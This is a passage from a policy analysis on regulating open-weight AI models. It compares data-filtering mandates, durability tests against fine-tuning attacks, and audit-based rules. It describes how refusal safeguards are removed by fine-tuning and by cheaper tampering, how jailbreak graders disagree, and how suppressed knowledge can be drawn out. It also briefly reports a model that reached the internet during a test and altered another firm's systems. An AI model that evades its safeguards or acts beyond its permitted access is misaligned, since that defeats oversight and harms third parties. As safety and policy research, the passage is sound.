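A regulator can't tell from statements like these whether the filtering was any good. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed public statements by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and found no precise account of what a developer had removed, how much it had removed, what method it had used or how it had judged the result. Casper and colleagues also complained in 2026 that the quantities were missing. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining, partly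 for competitive reasons and partly because of copyright.

A mandate could require disclosure, which might be its most useful short-term effect. But a developer worried about copyright claims will resist filing a detailed description of its training data, and outsiders would struggle to check the filing against data they cannot see.

### Writing the clause

The invented mandate for Model M requires the developer to run a listed classifier and delete every document it marks as hazardous biology. A real clause would need more detail, starting with a definition of hazardous biology. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they avoided defining it by adopting an existing set of questions. Casper and colleagues read the evidence as favouring the removal of whole scientific fields over niche topics, so a narrow definition may achieve little. A broad definition would remove more harmless text, and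 the benefit may grow slowly as more is deleted. In one of the protein models that Maiwald and colleagues trained, deleting about 42 times as many entries increased the effect on viral proteins by only 1.6 times.

Next, the regulator would have to choose a classifier, and Anthropic's filtering study suggests that this is harder than it looks. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It scored the classifiers by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls if a classifier misses harmful documents or flags harmless ones. A large Anthropic model with written instructions about what to flag scored highest, at 0.96, but was too expensive to run over a whole training set. A much smaller model, fine-tuned for the job, scored 0.94.

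The team then trained new models on the filtered data. With the small classifier alone, accuracy on weapons-related questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, with no significant loss elsewhere. When the team added the large classifier as a second step, the filtered model did slightly better on those questions than the unfiltered one. A regulator who ranked classifiers by F1 score would therefore have ranked the wrong one first. Chen and colleagues suspect that the F1 scores were misleading because a language model had written the test documents, which differ from real training data. The study also provides less evidence about open weights than its title might suggest, because the unfiltered model had little weapons-related knowledge to begin with and the team left resistance to fine-tuning for future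 work.

A regulator could set error rates instead of naming a classifier. In an invented training set of a billion documents, a million of them hazardous, a classifier that misses 5% of the hazardous documents and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would delete about ten million harmless documents and leave 50,000 hazardous ones, twice as many as O'Brien and colleagues used in their attack. The developer can lower the threshold to catch more hazardous documents, but this also deletes more harmless text. Small errors seem to matter. When Rathi and Radford deliberately corrupted some of their classifier's labels, even a slight rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Aggressive thresholds compensated for a poor classifier in their larger models, but reduced performance generally.

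The clause would also have to specify whether developers should remove whole documents or only phrases. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions. The model filtered by removing whole documents learned to refuse harmless questions almost as often as medical ones, but filtering by hiding phrases avoided this problem. A rule that named document filtering would commit developers to the cruder method.

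The clause should include a specific provision for synthetic data and cover every stage of training up to release. Developers now train on much text written by other models, and a model never trained on a hazardous paper could still learn its contents from the answers of one that was. A filter that runs only once, before pretraining, would miss any such text added later. Even deliberately false text can cause problems. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite hazardous biology documents with the facts wrong, hoping to mislead an attacker's model. Training on the rewritten documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because it taught them enough of the vocabulary to guess well.

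### If only filtering can pass the test

Supporters of a mandate can argue that a performance test would have the same result, since a test that models can pass only if their training data was filtered in effect requires filtering. *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*, by Lori Bennear and Cary Coglianese in The Regulatory Review, quotes a general remark by the US Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews federal regulations, that it is "misleading and inappropriate" to call a rule a performance standard when people have only one practical way to comply with it.

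GRAM roughly matches filtering in small models, and another method appears to beat it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents out of the training data. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. At about a billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to bring the model level with an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. Both amounts are small, and nobody knows whether the advantage would hold in a large model. GRAM and DETER both train on hazardous text that the clause for Model M orders the developer to delete, so the mandate, read literally, would forbid two of the most promising alternatives to filtering.

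Developers must apply all of these methods during pretraining. If safeguards added afterwards keep failing, a demanding test would in practice require work at that stage, and the complaint about a single feasible means would be largely right. The need to act during pretraining also weakens the claim that a mandate is easy on small developers. Filtering adds little to the costs of a company that pretrains its own model. But many small developers adapt someone else's open model and can't filter its training data, so they could only choose a base model whose maker had filtered it.

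The two rules would still reject different models. A simple mandate to filter would have allowed gpt-oss, whereas a test that only filtering could pass would at least reject models whose developers had filtered badly. The budget office's remark is about how much freedom a rule leaves the people it binds, but two rules that leave equally little freedom can protect the public to different degrees.

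A mandate is easier to defend if the regulator already knows which version of filtering works, because writing that version down would save each developer from discovering it through failed training runs. The regulator would then have to set the threshold and the error rates, and a required error rate is itself a performance test, applied to the classifier instead of the finished model. Such a test costs little, can be run early, and doesn't require anyone to build a dangerous model. However, as Chen and colleagues found, a classifier can do well on its own test and still make a poor filter.

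## The case for requiring a safety plan and an audit, and what laws and bills now ask

A performance test needs a reliable measure of durability, and a technique mandate needs a method that works. Regulators can't yet be confident that they have either. Supporters of process rules would therefore make each developer write its own plan for preventing misuse, follow it, report serious incidents and let outside auditors check its work. The regulator would see what developers try and how well it works before writing more specific rules.

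### Regulating the planning stage

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, divide a firm's work into planning, acting and output. A technique mandate applies at the acting stage, a performance test at the output stage, and a process rule, which they call management-based regulation, at the planning stage.

In their theory, the choice depends mainly on two conditions. Performance rules suit problems where the government can cheaply measure the harm, or something closely correlated with it. Technique rules suit industries where firms are similar and their technology changes slowly, because one prescription will then fit most of them for some time. If neither condition holds, the case for regulating management is strong.

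Open-weight models clearly fail the first condition, since testers can only try a sample of the possible attacks. They fail the second only in part, because the leading developers are few and train their models in broadly similar ways, so one filtering rule might suit most of them at any one time. But the technology is not stable, since GRAM and DETER, the two rivals to filtering, both appeared in 2026.

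Coglianese and Lazer also argue that requiring firms to plan makes them look for risks they would otherwise not think worth studying. For example, a process rule could have made Meta defend its reasons to an auditor for not testing its coding model against fine-tuning attacks.

One of their examples is Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points, a system that the US Department of Agriculture has required meat and poultry processors to follow since 1996. A processor charts every stage of production, identifies the points where it can control contamination, sets a limit for each and decides what to do if a batch exceeds it. The department offers examples, but the processor chooses the limits. The developer of Model M could treat data filtering as a control point and set a maximum share of hazardous documents that the filter may miss, but it might choose a lenient limit. The meat rules offer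 some protection against lenient limits, because inspectors can take their own samples and a firm that ships contaminated meat breaks the rules however good its plan looks. A process rule for AI lacks this protection unless someone also tests the model.

### Plans that say little

The best-known weakness of process rules is that firms can comply only on paper. Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms are unlikely to carry out costly plans unless the regulator can make them take the public's goals seriously. Some rules do little to ensure this. A Massachusetts law requires firms that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less, but it doesn't require them to follow the plans or make them public.

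Something similar has already happened in AI. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, supports transparency laws, but he observes in *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) that xAI complies with California's by publishing a bare document that describes its precautions in general terms. He sees no realistic way for California to demand more. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) argues that there are no real standards if companies can define safety for themselves. It wants the federal government to set minimum standards and to check both that each company's plan is adequate and that the company follows it.

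Once a developer publishes a model's weights, an audit that finds weak safeguards can only improve the next model. A process rule is therefore much less useful for open models unless someone reviews the plan, and preferably the model, before release.

### Laws and codes already in use

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. They can show compliance by following a Code of Practice, which LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes as voluntary and non-binding. OpenAI has signed it, but Meta declined to in 2025, so Meta must show compliance another way.

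The Code addresses fine-tuning attacks more directly than the American laws do. Its safety chapter calls for safeguards that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, and for developers to consider how they release the model. This performance standard within a process rule is loose because the Code sets no attack budget or required score, so a developer and the European Commission could reasonably disagree about what is sufficient.

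The same chapter suggests but does not require methods such as filtering the training data, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, and withholding the weights at first. For an open-weight model, only filtering the training data and withholding the weights seem likely to do much against a determined attacker. A developer that relied on refusals alone would have trouble meeting the Code's robustness requirement, even though refusal training is one of the methods the Code lists.

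The Commission has begun to use its powers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November. Those questions won't determine how much fine-tuning an open model has to withstand.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Large developers must publish a framework that describes their thresholds for catastrophic risk, their mitigations and their internal governance. They must also publish a report on each new model by the time they deploy it. The law does not require a particular method or test result, so the developer of an open-weight model can comply by describing what it does about tampering, even if it does very little.

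Parts of SB 53 suit open models badly. The framework has to cover the security of model weights, but protection against theft is irrelevant once the developer has published them. Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. But they can't see what people do with downloaded copies, so they may never discover the incident.

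New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act follow much the same design. Both allow only 72 hours for incident reports and set fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists all three state laws as enacted. Each requires only developers with large revenues to publish a framework. A small company that releases a capable open model would have fewer duties, although the danger from a tampered copy does not depend on the original developer's revenue.

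Illinois is the only one of the three to require an outside audit. Bullock considers the provision well designed for a state, but doubts that it will work. The auditor has to be competent and follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and the act gives no agency explicit power to write more detailed rules. The company also pays the auditor, so Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. Since tampering tests still have no standard procedure, an auditor could probably follow accepted practice without trying to fine-tune an open model.

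### Bills before Congress

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that Section 112 would make large developers hire an "independent verification organization" to audit them twice a year. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would license these auditors and could order extra audits.

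The auditors would check that a company had followed its plan and judge whether its precautions reached "acceptable levels" of protection against catastrophic risk, a term that the Office of Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists among the draft's definitions. Reaching those levels is a required result, though a very broad one. Bullock points out that CAISI would also set minimum requirements for audits. It could presumably have used that power to make auditors run fine-tuning attacks on open models, which would have introduced a performance test without Congress having to choose the numbers.

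But the draft doesn't clearly say what happens after a bad audit. CAISI could penalise a developer for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records. Bullock warns that a developer who hired an auditor and handed over the records might not have to act on the auditor's recommendations. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* calls the draft a "visibility" bill, because nothing in it prevents a company from deploying a model. This defect is especially serious for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the weights once they are released.

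For three years, the draft would also have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. It defines development to include training, fine-tuning and deciding before deployment whether a model meets safety thresholds. It would probably have blocked states from requiring data filtering or a durability test, neither of which it required itself.

The sponsors moved the core of the draft into a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) dates the bill to 23 July. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes an annual audit for large developers, a new emergency authority for the government and a narrower override of state law. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

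Two stronger bills have followed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with the revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. FRONTIER contains no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model and rely on independent organisations to assess it.

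The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November, and a discussion draft was out by 4 December. The Office of Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) says the bill would include safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers. Under the draft, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release.

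Such a law could contain a durability standard, but the regulator would have to write it. Neither the sponsors' announcement nor the comparison by Hashim and colleagues mentions fine-tuning or open weights. The evaluators might test an open model only in the form its developer planned to release. Most of the act would take effect only 18 months after it passed, and developers may publish several more generations of open models by then.

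Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating another approach, a duty of care that would require companies to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The bill would also let the government block some releases. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September. A duty of care would not specify the safeguard or the level of protection, and developers might not learn what it required until a court ruled.

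### The White House review and its exclusion of open weights

The Trump administration has used voluntary agreements, backed by some pressure. An executive order in June called for a voluntary programme to test advanced models before release. On 12 June the administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a closed model. According to Bullock, this forced the company to withdraw the model from public use. No government could have forced the withdrawal of an open-weight model in this way.

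It is therefore surprising that the White House's new review framework "apparently excludes" open-weight models, whether Chinese or American, as MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. He attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, a new industry group, against restrictions on Chinese open models. The administration has disclosed little about the framework, which it invited companies to look over in early August, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026).

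MacCarthy agrees with the campaign that a general ban would be a mistake, but he thinks open models should face the same review as closed ones. His example is Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model from Meta. During a cybersecurity test, it got onto the internet through a testing company's error and altered another firm's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why this should excuse the company from testing it as thoroughly.

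Defenders of the exclusion say that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless when anyone can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also defeat the safeguards of closed models, by fine-tuning the models or training another model on their answers. This argument is weaker than his Muse Spark example, because a company that sells access to a closed model can inspect a customer's training data and cut the customer off. A better reply is that reviewers can remove the safeguards themselves before testing, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If safeguards are easy to remove, open models need a more demanding review, and exempting them makes little sense.

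MacCarthy also wants the government to ban open models that fail. Hosting sites and cloud companies would have to obey the ban, and he expects most businesses and ordinary users to stay away from a banned model. That seems right, but a ban would do less to stop a skilled attacker who needs only one copy. He accepts that US law can't easily reach developers and computers abroad, and proposes making compliance a condition of access to the American market, which would also give the US leverage in safety talks with China.

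In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI made a separate promise to the White House by signing a four-point plan built around internal controls and independent audits, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The plan is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), but on 3 December the parties agreed that the companies would hire outside auditors by 31 December. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). Meta and Nvidia publish open-weight models, so the auditors could examine some of these if the companies let them.

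| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | Method required | Result required |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | In use; voluntary to sign | None, but suggests several, including data filtering | Robustness to attack, with no number |
| California SB 53 | In force | None | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted | None | None |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | Enacted | None; requires an audit | None |
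| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft; sponsors moved on to FRONTIER | None; requires audits | "Acceptable" protection, as judged by an auditor |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Proposed; not passed | None reported | No binding federal standard |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced; not passed | None reported | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | None announced | Standards that the government would set |
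| White House review | Voluntary | Not public | Not public; apparently excludes open weights |
| White House joint commitment | Nonbinding; auditors due by 31 December | Internal controls, with standards due in January | None reported |

### The open-weights letter

In the summer of 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations signed a letter in favour of open weights. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, summarises the letter's case that open models widen access, strengthen competition, give users more control and can improve security. The signatories asked policymakers to address genuine risks through targeted measures and to avoid sweeping restrictions. Amodei replied to the letter by asking for mandatory testing of both open and closed models.

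"Targeted" could describe either a test or a required method. But even a durability test that covers only biological weapons and the most capable models would work as a ban, which the signatories oppose, if no capable model could pass it. The signatories might find a filtering mandate easier to accept, because it doesn't stop anyone from publishing weights. It could still become sweeping if the regulator defined hazardous biology so broadly that open models were of little use to ordinary biologists.

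Slater offers a more precise principle, that a developer's duties should match what it knows and controls. His example is a 2025 California law that required operating system providers to collect users' ages and pass an age range to apps. Volunteers who maintain free systems such as Linux often have no user accounts for doing this, so legislators exempted anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it.

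A similar exemption for AI models would be hard to justify on Slater's own principle. The developer of an open-weight model chooses the training data and can attack the finished model before releasing it, so it controls what a filtering mandate or a durability test would cover. It has far less control over downloaded copies and often does not know how people use them. Incident reporting, which all three state laws already require, is therefore the duty that fits open models worst.

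## What a durability standard should measure: hazardous capability or continued refusal

A regulator writing a durability standard under a law like the SAFE AI Act would have to decide what testers should score after each attack. Testers could count how often the attacked model still refuses harmful requests or measure how much it knows or can do in a hazardous field, and a model can pass one test and fail the other.

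To measure refusal, testers give the attacked model a list of harmful requests. A grader, usually another language model, judges each response, and the score is the share of requests the model answered, called the attack success rate. To measure capability, testers give the model questions or tasks with known solutions, and the score is the share it gets right. If the model declines to answer, they try to test its knowledge another way, such as by reading the probability it assigns to each possible answer.

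### Two models after the same attack

Suppose testers run the same fine-tuning attack on two models, R and T. All the numbers in this example are invented. The testers send each model 200 harmful requests, then give it a four-option multiple-choice test on hazardous biology. As in the Model M example, the comparison model scores 40% on the biology test, so the limit is 45%.

| After the attack | Model R | Model T |
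|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 12 of 200 (6%) | 190 of 200 (95%) |
| Refusal test: answers no more than 10% | Pass | Fail |
| Hazardous biology score | 74% | 41% |
| Capability test: scores no more than 45% | Fail | Pass |

Random guessing would score 25%, so the biology scores overstate how many questions the models can answer without guessing. If a model can answer a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, its score is k + (1 − k)/4. By this formula, Model R can answer about 65% of the questions, Model T about 21%, and the comparison model 20%.

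For biological weapons, Model R is the more dangerous of the two. It has the knowledge, and only its refusals keep a user from getting it, whereas Model T answers readily but gets most of the biology wrong. Asking repeatedly may also get past Model R's refusals. If the model answers any given request with probability p, someone who asks K times gets at least one answer with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 6%, asking 30 times succeeds 84% of the time. But a 6% answer rate could also mean that Model R always answers the same 12 of 200 requests and never answers the other 188. Testers can find out which is true only by repeating each request.

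The order reverses for harms that need no special knowledge. Model T will write a threatening letter or a fake news story for anyone who asks, while Model R usually won't.

### What the public tests ask

The best-known capability test is *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which O'Brien and colleagues used on their filtered models. It has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. A public test of real weapons knowledge would help attackers, so the questions instead cover knowledge that leads to it, is closely related to it or forms part of it. For example, a cyberweapon needs a way to spread and something to trigger it, so a question might cover one of those parts. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

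Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack. They don't claim that a model with a high score could help, because it may still be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. The test is therefore better at showing that a model is safe than that it is dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues add that real help with a biological weapon may also require interpreting images and using tools, which WMDP doesn't test. A rule would also have to name a version of WMDP, because the reported number of questions varies. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning, lists 3,668 questions (1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry), almost 500 fewer than the original WMDP paper reports.

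StrongREJECT, a widely used test of harmful answers, has 313 requests in six categories: illegal goods and services, non-violent crime, hate and harassment, disinformation, violence, and sexual content. It has no category for weapons of mass destruction. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, give the score for each response as

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

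where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the grader's ratings for "specific" and "convincing" each run from 0 to 1. The score combines willingness with ability, which can give the wrong order when a regulator cares about one of them. Suppose the grader gives Model R's rare answers 0.9 for quality and Model T's frequent ones 0.4. Averaged over all 200 requests, Model R scores 0.05 and Model T 0.38, so the model that knows less biology looks seven times worse. The formula also has no term for whether an answer is true, and a grader without expertise may find a confident mistake convincing.

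Souly and colleagues chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so researchers can publish a model's responses safely. For the same reason, a high score shows that a model is willing to help, but not that its help is very useful.

HarmBench is broader, with 510 harmful behaviours, some involving chemical and biological weapons. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) count a response as harmful if the model clearly tried to do what the user asked, even if the code it wrote doesn't work, because they wanted to separate the strength of a model's safeguards from its skill. HarmBench is therefore close to a pure measure of refusal, and a high score doesn't show that the model could do any of the things it attempted.

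### The case for counting refusals

Refusal tests are fast and cheap. Souly and colleagues could run and grade a dozen attacks on all their requests in about 15 minutes for less than a dollar. Testers don't need biologists or secret questions, and one test can cover fraud, harassment and violence. Refusal training is also the safeguard developers use most often, so it seems reasonable to check whether it lasts.

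TamperBench, a public set of attacks and tests, is the closest thing to a ready-made standard of this kind. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters. They tried 40 settings for each attack on each model and kept the one that raised the StrongREJECT score most without greatly reducing the model's general ability. Under the most effective attack, every model scored above 0.74 out of 1.

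A strict limit on that score would currently forbid all 21 models. They include a version of Qwen3 with only 0.6 billion parameters, which seems very unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. A model that is harmless because it is ignorant gets no better score, except where its poor answers lower the quality ratings. Hossain and colleagues say their software could also evaluate safeguards based on ignorance, such as data filtering, but they didn't study these.

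A low score can also mislead. Before any tampering, the basic version of Mistral-7B scored 0.31 and the version trained to follow instructions scored 0.64. Hossain and colleagues think the basic version scored lower mainly because it was bad at following instructions. A regulator who saw only the scores might wrongly conclude that it had a safeguard.

The choice of grader can matter even more than the choice of model. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of grading eight attacks that work through the wording of a request. One attack translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its measured success rate was 96.0% with a simple search for refusal phrases, 62.7% with a trained classifier, and 2.7% with a language model following StrongREJECT's instructions. Of the 50 responses the researchers read, 31 had only translated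 the request back into English. No grader was always the strictest, since another attack scored 0% with the classifier but 37.3% with StrongREJECT's instructions.

Nguyen and colleagues had no human judgments to help decide between the graders, but Souly and colleagues collected them for 1,361 responses. Compared with those judgments, on a scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases overstated the harm by 0.48 on average, while their own grader was off by 0.01. That is good evidence against phrase-matching, but the test used requests that ordinary people could judge. A regulator would need to repeat the comparison with experts before using such a grader for biology.

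The standard also needs to set how many times each request is sent. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, unaltered, 100 times each. Judged by StrongREJECT's instructions, the model gave at least one harmful answer to half of them. Sending each request only once would have missed many of these.

### The case for measuring ability, and the trouble with drawing it out

A capability measure is closer to the harm the public fears. A developer can pass because its model lacks hazardous knowledge or skill, as gpt-oss did in some of OpenAI's tests, but a model that retains hazardous capabilities can't pass just by refusing requests. However, experts have to write the questions, and the measure covers only the fields they have written questions for, so WMDP, for example, can't show whether a model would help with blackmail.

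The larger problem is that testers measure only the ability they draw out. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse certain geography questions, a harmless stand-in for hazardous ones. Both copies refused all 159 questions, such as what the capital of Canada is, so a tester who asked only direct questions would have recorded complete success. They then had a smaller model suggest possible answers and checked how strongly the trained copies leaned towards "yes" when asked whether each was correct. When the right answer was among the suggestions, this method picked it 90.8% of the time with the trained copies, compared with 96.2% with the original model.

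An attacker would have gained little from this method. Across all 159 facts, the copies were right 83.7% of the time, while the smaller model's most frequent suggestion was right 85.2% of the time. Proud and Fram had also looked at some of the facts while planning the study. The experiment is convincing evidence that the knowledge was still there, but not that someone could have used the method to learn anything new.

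Scores can also overstate a model's capability. One of the attacks in *Deep Ignorance* raised the filtered models' scores on multiple-choice questions but not on the harder version of the test. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the attack taught the models to guess better.

Proud and Fram build the problem into their definition of success. In simplified form, a safeguard passes if

maximum of M(a(θ), f), over every attack a within the budget and every question format f, is no more than τ

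and the safeguard has cost the model no more than a set amount of its other abilities. Here M is the score on the knowledge the developer tried to remove, and τ is the limit. This adds a second maximum to the durability formula given earlier. Testers must now search over ways of asking as well as ways of attacking. The highest of many scores is likely to be partly luck, so they should choose the attack and format on one set of questions and report the score on another.

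They should also test the model in the form that people will run. Developers often train with high-precision numbers and then round them to save memory. In one of Proud and Fram's experiments, rounding removed 82% of the skill that a very gentle attack had restored. Stronger attacks kept almost all of their gains, so rounding is not a safeguard, but it could lead a tester to misjudge a model whose score was near the limit.

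Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that checking whether a released model lacks hazardous knowledge, without attacking it, can't work as a general guarantee of durability. Two models can give identical answers and hold the same information, yet relearn a subject at very different speeds. They tested this on the *Deep Ignorance* models by altering the filtered model's weights without changing its answers. In a short attack of 293 training steps, the altered model got about 69% of its training questions right, the same as the unfiltered model, while the original filtered model reached 58.5%.

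Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance of its own, but their results on questions held back from training are less decisive. The altered model scored 54%, compared with 60% for the unfiltered model and 45.3% for the filtered model in its original form. Filtering may have kept some of its advantage, but three runs of each model are too few to tell. The proof is a better guide for a regulator than the experiment because it shows that a score taken before any attack can't guarantee how the model will behave afterwards.

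### Attacks that involve no training

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) shows that if a safeguard suppresses harmful answers but leaves the knowledge in the model, people can defeat it with methods that take fewer resources than fine-tuning.

This exposes a gap in the invented performance test for Model M, in which testers were told to "run fine-tuning attacks". A model might keep refusing through all 10,000 steps and pass, even though an attacker with far less money could get the same knowledge out of it. The test should therefore cover any kind of tampering that fits within the budget, including kinds that cost almost nothing. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, calls resistance to fine-tuning an incomplete notion of durability and recommends testing at the level of prompts, internal signals and weights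 before release.

Testers also can't replace fine-tuning with an attack that takes less compute and assume that a model that withstands it will withstand fine-tuning. Proud and Fram trained three models to withstand one attack that needs no training. Under that attack, the models still refused between 89% and almost 100% of requests, but after eight steps of fine-tuning, they refused 20% or less.

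The gap undermines a refusal measure more than a capability measure. Testers who want to know what a model can do should first remove its refusals in the easiest way that works, as an attacker would. They still need fine-tuning to find out how quickly the model can relearn capabilities the developer removed.

### Compared with what?

Whichever score a regulator chooses, it needs a baseline to compare the score with. Suppose an attacked model scores 48% on a test of hazardous biology (the numbers here are again invented). Four reasonable baselines each give a different impression of that score.

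| Comparison | Its score | Difference | Natural conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model before the attack | 30% | 18 points higher | The attack restored a lot |
| An unprotected twin after the same attack | 66% | 18 points lower | The safeguard held a lot back |
| The best rival open model after the same attack | 47% | 1 point higher | The release adds little |
| A novice with a search engine | 35% | 13 points higher | The model would help a novice |

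The model before the attack is the easiest baseline to obtain, but probably the worst. It may score low only because it refuses to answer, as gpt-oss did on one of OpenAI's biology tests. A rule that limits the rise in a score also favours models with weak safeguards. In TamperBench, Mistral-7B-Instruct's score rose by only 0.26, from 0.64 to 0.90 at worst, because the model was already answering so many harmful requests before the attack.

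An unprotected twin is a model trained in the same way but without the safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues trained one, so they could measure how much filtering had achieved. For a leading model, a twin would mean paying for pretraining twice and creating the dangerous model that the safeguard was supposed to prevent. Comparing the two models also measures the safeguard's effect rather than the danger that remains, since a safeguard could remove half of a very large hazard and still leave too much. The clause for Model M instead uses a twin that never trained on hazardous biology. That makes a better limit but is just as expensive at full size, so a regulator would probably have to estimate either twin's score from smaller models.

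Testing rival models takes few resources, but the gpt-oss study showed that the baseline they provide changes over time, and they also need to undergo the attack.

A comparison with a novice using a search engine comes closest to measuring whether a release makes an attack easier, but it is also the hardest to run well. For HarmBench, one of the researchers sampled 20 harmful behaviours from each of three collections and spent ten minutes on Google looking for each answer. The searches succeeded for 55% and 50% of the samples from two older collections, but for none of the samples from HarmBench's own "contextual" behaviours, which come with specific background material, such as a description of the person to be deceived. Only one person ran the 60 searches, but the results suggest that a short search could find much of what the older tests count as harm. A serious version would need many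 participants and harder tasks, and would probably take months. A regulator could run one every year or two to set the limit, then use a cheaper test on each new model.

### The attacked model still has to work

An attack that removes a model's refusals can also remove most of its ability. When Hossain and colleagues searched for the attack settings that made Qwen3-8B's answers score as most harmful, without considering anything else, the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell from 59% to 18%. A model this impaired may agree to anything, but it is unlikely to give competent help. For their main results, they therefore accepted only attacks that lowered the MMLU-Pro score by no more than a tenth of its original value, which for this model means to about 53%.

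The size of that allowance affects the result. When Hossain and colleagues raised it to a fifth, they found more harmful versions of several models. An attacker who wants help with one branch of biology may not care if the model gets worse at law and history, so a tight limit on general damage could exclude attacks that matter. It would be safer to measure general ability in the skills the hazardous task requires, such as following a long procedure, and report the worst result at several levels of damage.

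General ability also has to be measured because a developer can make a model look safe by ruining it. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, combine the two concerns in one number. During an attack of 500 steps they test the model every 100 steps and calculate

safety × general ability

where safety is the share of WMDP biology questions the model gets wrong, and general ability is its average accuracy on three ordinary tests. They then combine the results over the whole attack. A version of Llama 3 with tamper-resistant training had a safety score of 0.917, yet it came last of eleven models because its general ability was only 0.144. Guessing would score roughly 0.75 for safety and 0.25 for ability, so this model did worse than guessing on both. It had probably stopped giving usable answers.

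Multiplying the safety and ability scores detects a model whose general ability has been ruined, but the product would make a poor legal limit. A model with 0.5 for safety and 0.8 for ability gets the same 0.40 as one with the scores reversed, although the first has far more hazardous biology knowledge. A regulator would do better to set a maximum for hazard and report general ability alongside it.

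### Harms that neither score captures

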